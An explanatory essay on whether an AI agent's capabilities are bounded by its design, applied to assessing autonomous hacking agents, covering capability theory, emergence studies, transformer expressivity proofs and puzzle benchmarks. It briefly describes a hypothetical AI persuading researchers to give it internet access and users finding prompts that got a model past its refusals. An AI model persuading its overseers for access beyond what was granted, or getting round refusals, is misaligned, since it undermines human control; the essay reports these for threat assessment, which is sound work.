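# Are AI capabilities bounded by system design, and what does the answer mean for assessing the threat from autonomous cyber agents?

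## What does it mean to say that an AI system's capabilities are bounded by its design?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a trained neural network works towards a goal over many steps, choosing an action, observing the result and choosing again. Developers have built agents for software engineering, scientific research and customer service, and some build them to break into computer networks, often to test the defences. Judging the danger from a hacking agent requires knowing what it can and cannot do. One common view is that an AI system can do only what its architecture and training allow, so an assessor can set an upper limit from the design and disregard anything beyond it. The opposing view is that no one could work out such a limit from the design of an agent that uses more computation, writes its own tools, revises its own methods or trains further models.

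People disagree partly because the phrase "bounded by design" can refer to four different claims. Telling them apart requires knowing what an agent consists of.

### The parts of an agent

The core of an agent is the *model*, a trained neural network. A neural network passes data through layers of simple processing nodes, and each connection between nodes has a *weight*, a number that sets its strength. The *architecture* is the fixed plan of computation, which specifies how many layers there are, how they connect, and what each does to the data. Most leading general-purpose models use an architecture called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism lets the network draw on the parts of the input that matter most at each point.

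An architecture does nothing useful until training replaces its random initial weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, describes two stages of training. In pre-training, developers expose the network to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the network with further examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that a checker can confirm as correct. Developers normally freeze the weights after post-training, so every user gets the same weights until the next update.

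The amount of computation a model uses on a task can vary even when its weights are frozen. A language model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens, and developers now train many models to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Longer reasoning uses more *inference compute*, the computation a model uses while working on a task.

The *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it instructions, memory, tools and a loop in which to act. The model and the scaffold together make up the *agent*. What the agent can access depends on where someone runs it. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish an agent's technical access from its permissions. For example, an agent may be able to read posts on a social media site but lack authorisation to publish any. *Affordances*, in the broad sense that covers both, are the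 tools, permissions, money and access that an agent has in a given setting. Usage varies between documents. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, counts an agent's components and design as affordances and uses "capabilities" only for things like executing code.

An example shows how the parts interact. Suppose someone gives a model the source code of a program, several thousand lines long, and asks it to find a security flaw in three separate runs, with the same weights each time. On the first run, the model gets one reply and can only read the code. On the second, a scaffold adds a code interpreter, so the model can run the program on inputs it chooses and observe the results. On the third, the model keeps the interpreter and also gets a hundred times the token budget and a file of notes from earlier failed attempts. Suppose the model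 finds the flaw only on the third run.

### Four claims in one phrase

**Intent.** In this sense, a bounded system does only what its makers intended. This is close to true of older kinds of automation. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, gives the example of an assembly-line robot that performs the same weld thousands of times and "operates within strict boundaries". Engineers specified the weld, but nobody specified a procedure for finding flaws in the program above. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that models of this kind learn to accomplish tasks from data instead of following hand-written instructions. Its glossary defines "emergent capabilities" as those that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the training set-up. The makers chose the data and the rewards, but that doesn't settle whether the resulting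 model matches what they intended.

**Architecture.** A system's architecture is its fixed plan of computation, which limits what it can compute. This is a mathematical claim. If such a limit holds for a task, it holds for every possible setting of the weights, so further training would not help. Theorists have proved results of this type. In debates about security tools, though, people often use "architecture" more loosely. Mayoral-Vilches, whose company develops its own hacking agent, argues that moving from automation to autonomy requires "fundamentally different architectures". He ranks security tools on a six-level scale, and no system had reached the top level, full autonomy, when he wrote in 2025.

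Mayoral-Vilches's main example is XBOW, an automated penetration tester (a tool that attacks a client's systems to find their weaknesses) that had reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where people report security flaws. XBOW's staff reviewed the findings before submitting them, which he takes as proof that the tool was only semi-autonomous. But XBOW said the review was required by HackerOne's policy on automated tools, and that policy has no bearing on what a transformer can compute. He also points out that such tools needed people to judge unusual cases and to sort serious flaws from trivial ones. This is evidence about the tools' skill, but it doesn't show that the architecture is the cause, since weak training or a thin scaffold would produce the same shortfall.

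A model's weights are fixed when its **training** ends, but it is doubtful that what the agent knows and can do is fixed too. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024), a proposal from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a model that has no offensive cyber capability of its own. The system may acquire one if its operator puts the documentation for offensive software into the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request). The weights stay the same, but the system behaves differently because its output also depends on the text the model is given.

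**Affordances**, the tools and permissions around the system, limit what it can bring about. An agent without a network connection cannot send an email, even if it can write one. This is the easiest of the four claims to verify and also the easiest to overturn, because whoever runs an agent usually sets its affordances. A developer can ship a model with no tools, and a customer can connect it to a command line the same day.

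In the flaw-finding case, giving the model an interpreter, rather than limiting it to a single reply, changes the affordance bound. The model can now run the program on a given input instead of predicting what it would do. The weights and architecture stay the same, but part of the computation happens outside the network, so a proof about the network alone no longer establishes what the agent can compute.

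The step to the third run moves two bounds. The larger budget changes the agent's affordances. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI models, lists access to computational power as an affordance, along with access to tools. The notes record which guesses about this particular program were wrong. Training never supplied that information, so the notes move the training bound for the agent without changing the model's weights. The intent bound does not move at either step. If the makers meant to sell a coding assistant, they meant to do so on all three runs, and the agent still found the flaw on the third.

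### Capability, performance and propensity

An assessor asked whether this model "can" find the flaw could truthfully answer no after the first run and yes after the third. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for this by defining capabilities as the tasks that something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". A *capability ceiling* is therefore the hardest task that a stated system can complete with stated tools, budget and effort.

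On one account, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes from Harding and Sharadin, a system has the capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Harding and Sharadin's own paper, *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), also separates generic claims, such as that a batter can hit a home run, from specific ones, such as that he can hit one on the next pitch. If a model's single reply misses a flaw in a program, this refutes only the specific claim that the model could, in that reply, find the flaw from the text alone. People who report the result tend to state it generically, as "the model cannot find flaws in programs of this size".

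A third quantity is measured performance, the score a system gets on a particular test, which can overstate or understate what the system can do. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems often do better on tests than in practical use, because tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. But tests may well understate what an attacker could do, because a test with poor tools and a small budget gives a lower score than a determined attacker would get from the same model.

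Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of capability according to the affordances a system has or could have. A system's *contextual* capabilities are the behaviours it could exhibit with its current affordances. Its *reachable* capabilities also include what it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from there. In their example, a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web has six-digit addition as a reachable capability, because it can navigate to an online calculator. Its *absolute* capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Holding a conversation is still an absolute capability of a model in cold storage, even though the model has no contextual capabilities.

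Reachable capabilities matter most for security work because they include what a system could do with access that nobody granted at the outset. An agent with a command line but no interpreter might install one. Sharkey and colleagues consider a highly capable system that can only exchange messages with researchers through a terminal. It might persuade them to give it internet access, in which case its reachable capabilities would be large even though its contextual capabilities looked tiny.

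The absolute set is harder to use. "Any hypothetical set of affordances" includes very powerful tools, so a model that can type a command would count as absolutely capable of whatever the best program receiving that command can do. That ceiling is too high to be much use to an assessor. Under this scheme, a new prompt also changes absolute capabilities, because the prompt is part of the system, but a new tool does not. The notes on the third run would therefore change the absolute set and the interpreter on the second would not, though a person defending the program would have no reason to care which of the two made the difference. Stix and colleagues, who build on the same definitions, say more simply that capabilities have some absolute limit and that how close a system gets to it depends partly on its affordances.

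*Propensity* is what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it could do. Sharkey and colleagues use refusals as their example. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, usually declined to write harmful content, but some users found prompts that got it to comply. In a security test, a model that declines to look for flaws and a model that looks but finds nothing both report no flaws. A tester who cannot tell the two apart will record the first model's propensity to refuse as an inability to find flaws.

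Capabilities and propensities also differ in how they affect performance and in what evidence establishes them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that more of a capability consistently improves performance, while too much or too little of a propensity can do damage. In flaw-finding, for example, a model with too little caution raises many false alarms, and one with too much suppresses real findings. One success in any setting is enough to establish a capability, but evidence about a propensity has to come from a representative sample of settings, and Sharkey and colleagues expect that evidence to be much harder to gather.

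*Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises what developers commit to when they sign the EU code: elicitation methods at least as good as the state of the art, matched to the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. Its examples are changes to run-time computation, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) and prompts. Most of these change one of the bounds above, so a tester who leaves them out measures the limit of one configuration, which may be well below what the model can do in another. Sharkey and colleagues cite a fine-tuning method that drastically improved a language model's performance with between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the computation used in its pre-training. An attacker with a copy of the weights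 could afford such fine-tuning long before he could afford to train a model from scratch.

### Why an assessor cares

A *threat model* describes who or what might attack, with which abilities and resources, and against which targets. Defenders use it to decide what to test for, what to monitor and where to spend money. If defenders accept a claim that an attacker cannot do X, they remove X from the threat model.

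Testing gives such statements weak support. Sharkey and colleagues write that observing a system's behaviour can show that it has a capability, but cannot conclusively show that it lacks one. They hoped that research into the internal workings of networks would eventually fill this gap, but judged that field to be in its infancy. Lists of what AI cannot do usually make the weaker, observational kind of claim. The list in the *International AI Safety Report*, based on evidence published before December 2025, gives the view of most experts and includes "independently executing multi-day projects". None of its entries follows from a theorem about transformers, and any of them could stop being true with a new model or a better scaffold for an old one.

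Some developers have chosen not to assume that their models are incapable of a given harm. In 2025, according to the same report, several released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. They took this precaution without having shown that the models could do so.

Wrongly denying that an agent has an ability does more harm than wrongly crediting it with one. If an assessor credits an agent with an ability it lacks, the defenders waste some effort, and later tests give them a chance to notice the mistake. Suppose instead the assessor has seen only the first of the three runs and writes that the model cannot find flaws in programs of this size. The defenders then have no reason to repeat the test with an interpreter or a larger budget, or to watch for attacks that depend on such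 a flaw. Nothing in their own records will contradict the assessment, and the first evidence against it may come when someone else runs the model with the third run's setup.

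## Can a system do things its designers did not intend or foresee?

The belief that a machine does only what its makers intended is older than the electronic computer. In *Notes by the Translator* (1843), Ada Lovelace warned readers against exaggerating the powers of the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She did expect it to influence science indirectly, because people would gain new insight into their formulae by having to recast them for the engine.

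A century later, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, treated her remark as one of the standard objections to the idea of a thinking machine. He first replied that Lovelace's lack of evidence that a machine could learn was not evidence that none could. He then considered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never surprise us. He answered that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He attributed the objection to the mistaken assumption that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences.

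Turing expected critics to say that the machine deserved no credit for such surprises. Perhaps it doesn't, but knowing who deserves the credit doesn't help anyone predict a machine's behaviour.

### The draughts program that outplayed its author

The dispute became more concrete when a program learned to beat the man who wrote it. Arthur Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), described a draughts program that he had built at IBM, largely in his spare time. It chose its moves by looking ahead. It listed the positions that could arise over the next few moves, gave each a score, and picked the move with the best outcome on the assumption that the opponent would reply as well as possible. The score was a weighted sum of features of the board:

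score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f is a feature, such as how freely the pieces can move, and each w is a weight that sets how much that feature counts and whether it is good or bad. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time, and left the program to find the weights.

It found them by playing against itself as two players, which Samuel called Alpha and Beta. At each turn Alpha compared its score for the board one move earlier with the score it now got by looking further ahead. If the two differed, the earlier score was probably wrong, and Alpha adjusted its weights to bring such scores closer to the look-ahead result. It also replaced features that kept proving uninformative with others from the reserve list. Beta kept the same weights throughout a game and adopted Alpha's whenever Alpha won. After Alpha had lost or fallen behind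 three times, the program set Alpha's heaviest weight to zero to get it out of what was presumably a dead end.

Samuel's program played extremely poorly in the first seven games of a 28-game trial. By the last seven, people described it as a better-than-average player. At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. Two of them lost the top place and later regained it with their signs reversed, so what had counted in a position's favour now counted against it. Samuel cautioned that he had run too few games to show that the learning was fully stable, but he reported that a computer could learn in eight or ten hours of play to beat the person who had programmed it.

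Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought this result should worry people. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. He argued that IBM's learning machines showed originality both in their tactics and in how they weighted their strategy, and that they were no longer under the "completely effective control" of the man who made them. He conceded that people might, in principle, come to understand any machine they built, but he worried that they would understand it too late. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

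Samuel replied in the same journal, *Science*, that September. In the part of his answer reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie" and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He says any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules.

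Samuel and Wiener agreed about what the program had done, but they asked different questions about it, and their answers are compatible. Samuel asked where its behaviour came from, and since he could trace every weight back to a rule he had written, he saw no will in it but his own. Wiener asked whether people could understand such behaviour in time to correct it. In comments on Wiener's work that he drafted for a mathematician at Pittsburgh, Samuel (1981) still complained that people who shared Wiener's later views were "flaying the computer for man's failings". A defender can fully accept that complaint, because it is about blame. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network, its makers may well be at fault, but the hospital still needed to know beforehand that the agent could do it.

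### Where the argument breaks

Set out in steps, Samuel's argument runs as follows:

1. A program does only what its instructions determine.
2. Its makers wrote the instructions.
3. So the program does only what its makers put into it.

This limits what the program can do only if its makers intended, or could at least foresee, everything they put in. That assumption is false even for simple programs. Anyone with a little training can write a ten-line program that prints the millionth prime number. The code completely determines the output, but the programmer may not know the number.

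Security flaws in software are a better counterexample. They are behaviour that follows from a program's instructions but that its programmers neither wanted nor noticed. If programmers always knew what their instructions would do, there would be hardly any such flaws for a hacking agent to find. Samuel's argument is therefore a poor reason to dismiss hacking agents, because the flaws they look for show that its premise is false.

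Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, found the same gap in the Book of Job. On the orthodox view, the Devil is God's creature and seems to get all his power to act from God, but the story treats their contest as real. Wiener resolved this by not taking omnipotence literally. A creator with limited powers, such as a programmer, can lose a game to something he made.

The second premise also fails for trained models, because their makers did not write the weights, which determine most of what the models do. In his 1959 paper, Samuel distinguished two ways to make a machine learn: rewarding and punishing a randomly connected network until it behaved as desired, or designing a highly organised system to learn only certain specific things. He chose the second because the networks anyone could then build were far too small, though he expected the first to lead to general-purpose learning machines.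 Today's language models are much closer to the first. When Samuel wrote that nothing comes out which has not been put in, the machine he knew best used a hand-made list of 38 features. He could say what each feature measured, but nobody can do the same for the billions of weights in a large model.

If "put in" is read broadly enough to cover whatever results from the chosen data and training method, the argument holds for every model, including one that breaks into networks against its makers' wishes, so it can't rule anything out.

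### Surprises in trained models

Much of the debate over whether developers can predict what a model will learn has been about *emergent abilities*. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected many examples, including some arithmetic tasks on which models scored close to zero across a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply.

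*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and earns a mark only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is p²⁰. As p rises from 0.7 to 0.9 to 0.99, the score rises from under 0.1 per cent to about 12 per cent to about 82 per cent, so steady improvement on each token can look like a sudden jump. When the paper rescored arithmetic answers with a measure that gave partial credit, the jumps largely disappeared. It also found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, occurred under just two measures, neither of which gave partial credit.

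Later work offers some support to both sides. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction error fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning weaker models on a task could predict when stronger models would manage it without fine-tuning. In the best cases, the predictions worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation. That warning is useful but limited, because developers routinely increase computation by more than that.

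A smooth curve under partial credit is only partly reassuring to a defender, because an intrusion either succeeds or fails, and the all-or-nothing score often matches the damage better. The practical lesson from Schaeffer and his colleagues is to record how far a model gets on the tasks it fails. A tester who counts only complete successes may score a model at zero on every task just before it starts to succeed.

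### Where Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from

Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced in 2026, can find flaws in software and write working exploits for them. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and that the skill was a by-product of general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

This is the company's description of its own training, and an outsider would need to see the training data and the rewarded tasks to check it. The word "explicitly" also makes the claim narrow, because a developer can truthfully say that it did not set out to produce a skilled hacker even if it gave the model a great deal of practice in the skills hackers use.

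The counter-view is that a model's skill at security should not be very surprising, because laboratories train their models heavily on coding and on tasks that resemble security work. Working out why a program crashes on a strange input is ordinary debugging, and it also uncovers many security flaws. The public text used in pre-training includes vulnerability reports, published exploit code and worked solutions to capture-the-flag tasks (security puzzles solved by recovering a hidden string). Many of these puzzles suit reinforcement learning as well as programming exercises do, because a checker can mark them automatically.

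The counter-view is persuasive about foresight, because anyone who watched models get better at understanding and repairing large programs had good reason to expect them to get better at attacking those programs. But it doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement, which is about what the company intended. Most likely, the skill was unintended in that narrow sense and broadly foreseeable, though its strength and timing were harder to predict. Either way, an assessor who ruled out exploitation because a product description said "coding assistant" would have been wrong.

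A system's design still sets limits. Samuel's program had several that had little to do with what he wanted. It could never look more than 20 moves ahead, because that filled the memory set aside for the purpose. It could choose among the features on its list but could not invent new ones, since Samuel had found no satisfactory way to make it do so. After 28 games it still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a corner of the board, although he wanted it to win. Wiener noticed that the draughts machines were clumsy in the endgame and attributed this to their using the same strategy at every stage of the game. He suggested having the machine work out a separate policy for when few pieces remained. An observer who knew how the program worked could therefore identify a real limit, explain it, and say what design change might remove it, which he could not have done from knowing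 only what Samuel intended.

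## Does the architecture limit what an agent can compute?

If transformers have a limit like the 20-move horizon of Samuel's draughts program, an assessor could derive a ceiling on an agent's capabilities from its design, without running any tests. *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) tries to derive such a ceiling from the amount of arithmetic a transformer does.

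### The argument from counting operations

A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. Its attention mechanism compares every token with every other, so an input of N tokens takes about N² comparisons, each requiring about d multiplications. Computer scientists write this as O(N²·d), meaning that as the input gets longer, the work grows no faster than N²·d times some constant. The amount of work does not depend on how hard the question is. Sikka and Sikka report that a small Llama model always performs 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt, whether the prompt is a question about renewable energy or a number puzzle.

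Some tasks require more computation than the model performs. The paper's Theorem 1 states that if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity O(n³) or higher, where n is smaller than N, a language model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". Sikka and Sikka also count a right answer reached by accident as a hallucination. The proof relies on the time-hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. The theorem states that with enough extra time, a computer can solve some yes-or-no problems that no method could solve within the original limit. A machine that always stops after about N²·d steps must therefore fail on some problems that need more steps.

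One of Sikka and Sikka's examples is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, because each of the n² entries in the result needs n of them. Another example is checking whether a proposed route through n cities is the shortest, a version of the travelling-salesperson problem. Brute force requires comparing the route with (n−1)!/2 others, or roughly 10¹⁷ for 20 cities. Sikka and Sikka conclude that one agent cannot, in general, check another's work. They consider this especially relevant to software, which people now use language models both to write and to verify.

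If the theorem held for agents, it would give an assessor a ceiling that no amount of training could remove.

### Where the count goes wrong

The main problem is that N²·d is the number of operations needed to produce one token, and models produce many. The software normally stores its earlier work, so each new token takes only about d operations for every token before it. A reply of T tokens then takes up to about T·(N+T)·d operations. If the model writes N² tokens, the total is roughly N⁴·d, more than a task of N³ steps requires. The time-hierarchy theorem applies to a machine with a fixed time limit, and a model that may keep writing has no such limit.

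The formula is also a poor guide to the number of operations at any particular problem size. This Llama model has a width (d) of 3,072, so N²·d is less than a million for the 17-token prompt. The measured count was over 100,000 times larger, because most of the computation at that length happens in parts of the network that the formula leaves out.

Matrix multiplication is a poor example even for a model that writes nothing extra. If the prompt lists both matrices, it contains at least 2n² tokens, so N²·d is at least 4n⁴·d, which exceeds n³. The time-hierarchy theorem guarantees that some problems take n³ steps, but it doesn't show that matrix multiplication is one of them, and mathematicians have known faster methods since 1969.

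An agent with a code interpreter can run the n³ steps outside the network. It can write three nested loops in a few dozen tokens and let an ordinary processor do the billion multiplications that n = 1,000 requires. Theorem 1 mentions agents, but its proof covers only computation inside the model.

Sikka and Sikka are right that checking an answer can be harder than producing it, but the difficulty depends on the claim being checked. A checker can confirm that a route through 20 cities is shorter than 500 kilometres by adding up 20 distances, but confirming that it is the shortest means ruling out every other route. Dynamic programming, a method from the 1960s that reuses the answers to smaller versions of the problem, can find the shortest route through n cities in about n²·2ⁿ steps. For 20 cities, that is about 420 million steps, which a laptop can do in a few seconds. The figure of 10¹⁷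 assumes that the checker compares the routes one by one.

If the limit Sikka and Sikka argue for constrains anyone in security, it constrains defenders more than attackers. Attackers mostly need checks that take little computation. Someone who thinks a certain input will crash a program can run the program and see. A defender who wants to prove that a program has no flaws must make a claim about every possible input, and the argument has some force there. Sikka and Sikka mention model checking, which verifies software by exploring all the states it can reach. The number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components.

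Sikka and Sikka anticipate the objection that reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer. They reply that each step still has the same limited complexity, which the computation needed for a single step may exceed, and that the token budget is far smaller than many complex tasks would require. They present this as intuition and promise a more rigorous analysis. In the first reply, they overlook that a long computation usually breaks down into very easy steps, as long division does. The second is a fair practical point, but whoever runs the model sets the budget, and how much a larger one helps has to be measured.

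They also concede that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". This is hard to reconcile with a theorem about agents, since an agent's scaffold calls a model repeatedly and passes the results from one call to the next.

### What theorists have proved

Counting operations shows whether a transformer has time for a computation, but not whether it can perform the right operations. To answer the second question, theorists compare transformers with the *Turing machine*, an idealised computer that Turing described in 1936. It has a finite set of internal states, an endless tape divided into cells, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed table specifies what the head writes, which way it moves and which state the machine enters next. A system is *Turing complete* if it can carry out every computation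 that a Turing machine can, given enough time and memory. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the programming language Python as an example of a Turing-complete system and simple regular expressions (patterns for searching text) as an example of one that is not.

A transformer can compute the least when it reads its input and answers in a single pass. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results. Theorists treat the single pass as a circuit of simple logic gates. Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, the circuit has a fixed depth, however long the input. If the precision of the numbers inside the model grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length, one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits of reasonable size can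 solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates (a majority gate outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1). If the precision is fixed, one pass can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates.

The architecture limits what a transformer can compute without intermediate steps, and the limit affects a task that matters in security. The task is to determine whether an intruder on one machine could reach another through a chain of one-way network connections. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lists this among the problems that a transformer answering without intermediate steps cannot solve in general, even with ideal weights. The result depends on standard but unproved conjectures about complexity classes, including TC⁰, which bounds what such a transformer can compute. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that no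 one has ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem computers can solve in polynomial time, although most theorists believe it is much smaller.

A model can compute more when it is allowed to write intermediate steps. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much more for different numbers of steps. The last row of the table comes from later work that Kolaitis and Sengupta describe.

| Reasoning steps allowed for an input of length n | What some transformer can solve |
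|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Also anything a finite-state machine can recognise |
| About n² | Also whether one point in a network can reach another |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the class P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

The proofs use the model's own output as the Turing machine's tape. At each step, the model outputs the symbol the machine would write and the direction its head would move. To read the current cell, the model adds up the past moves to locate the head, finds the last step when the head was there, and reads the symbol it wrote then. Attention suits this because it lets a model look up earlier tokens.

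Merrill and Sabharwal rely on some idealisations. Their attention mechanism divides its weight equally among the best-matching tokens and ignores the rest, and they slightly generalise the step that rescales numbers between layers. They also warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is "likely intractable in practice". If an input of n tokens needed n² steps, a model given 10,000 tokens would have to write 100 million.

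These results also rely on precision that grows with the input, whereas a real model's precision is fixed. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with fixed precision is not Turing complete when inputs can be of any length, even if it reasons step by step. For example, the sums 1+1, 1+1+1 and so on all have different answers. As the sums get longer, the numbers that encode each token's position start to repeat and some attention weights round down to zero, so the model eventually cannot give every sum its own answer. The result depends on how one models the transformer, and the paper cites other theorists who obtained Turing completeness with constant-size models under different assumptions.

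In a transformer with unlimited precision and L layers, changing one token of an n-token input changes the output by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, which shrinks towards zero as the input grows. Such a model cannot do arithmetic on inputs of every length if it must score each correct token above the alternatives by some fixed margin. It is still an open problem whether a transformer with unlimited precision is Turing complete without conditions like this margin.

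Agents can compute more. Qiao and colleagues' proof shows how to build an agent that gives the same answers as any given Turing machine. The agent has one transformer that decides what to do next, another that does it, a memory, and a few simple tools that pass text between them and check whether to stop. Its transformers have fixed precision, and it goes through its loop once for each step of the Turing machine. The transformers differ from one Turing machine to another, but some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can imitate any other machine from a description of it. An agent built to match a universal machine could therefore run any program given to it as input.

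An accompanying experiment used 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operations. Models either answered in a single reply or worked as agents, choosing and computing one operation at a time while the scaffold only fetched the numbers and wrote back the result. At 30 operations, the agents scored 18 to 35 percentage points higher than the single replies on three fairly small models. On short expressions the agents were sometimes worse, because every extra call is another chance to make a mistake. Qiao and colleagues offer the experiment as a proof of concept, and it involves only arithmetic.

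The negative theorem is little help to an assessor. It shows that a single transformer must fail on inputs beyond some length, but it doesn't limit what the transformer can do with a program of ordinary size. A laptop isn't strictly Turing complete either, because its memory is finite, yet it can run hacking software. The positive theorem is more relevant in practice, because nearly every hacking agent already has a loop, a memory and tools.

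### Puzzles that reasoning models fail

Tests on actual models have seemed to show a much lower limit than any of these theorems implies. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ−1 moves. The models had to list every move, and a single wrong one meant failure.

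On every puzzle, accuracy fell to about zero beyond a certain size, which for the Tower of Hanoi was around eight disks, or 255 moves. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they were mostly well under their 64,000-token limit. Supplying the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Sikka and Sikka cite the study as evidence that longer reasoning doesn't overcome the bound they describe.

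Some of the study's own results suggest a different cause. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. In that puzzle, three actors and their agents must cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. If the architecture limited the number of steps, a model that could complete 31 moves in one puzzle would not be stopped by that limit at 11 in another. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web probably contains few examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles, in which case the failure would be due to training rather than architecture.

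River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and scored them as failures. Lawsen (2025) pointed this out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. The error is serious, but it doesn't explain why a model failed with three pairs.

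Lawsen also argued that the models hit limits on answer length. At ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, but the models failed with far fewer disks. Lawsen says they cut their lists short by choice, and one model did write that it would stop to avoid making the list too long. Shortened lists can explain only some of the failures, because Shojaee and colleagues also recorded where the first wrong move occurred, and with eight disks it was typically around move 50.

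In a test more relevant to agents, also from the reply, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The program is a textbook exercise that the models probably remembered, so their success is weaker evidence of how well they would handle an unfamiliar problem. Still, it shows that a model's failure to write out 255 moves by hand is little evidence of what the same model can do with an interpreter.

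The collapse persisted in the next generation of models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. Accuracy dropped abruptly, often by more than 50 per cent, beyond a complexity threshold that varied with the task, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. Developers have since released stronger models.

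A very small, constant error rate can make a model's success rate collapse suddenly as puzzles get longer. By Utsho and colleagues' own formula, a model that gets each move right with probability p completes the n-disk Tower of Hanoi with a probability of about p^(2ⁿ−1). At p = 0.999, that is 77 per cent for eight disks, 36 per cent for ten and under 2 per cent for twelve. This undermines their argument that a model really following an algorithm should get worse gradually, and that an abrupt drop suggests reliance on superficial patterns. All-or-nothing scoring made abilities seem to emerge suddenly for the same reason. A constant error rate does not explain everything, since Shojaee and colleagues found that models sometimes went wrong earlier on larger puzzles than on smaller ones.

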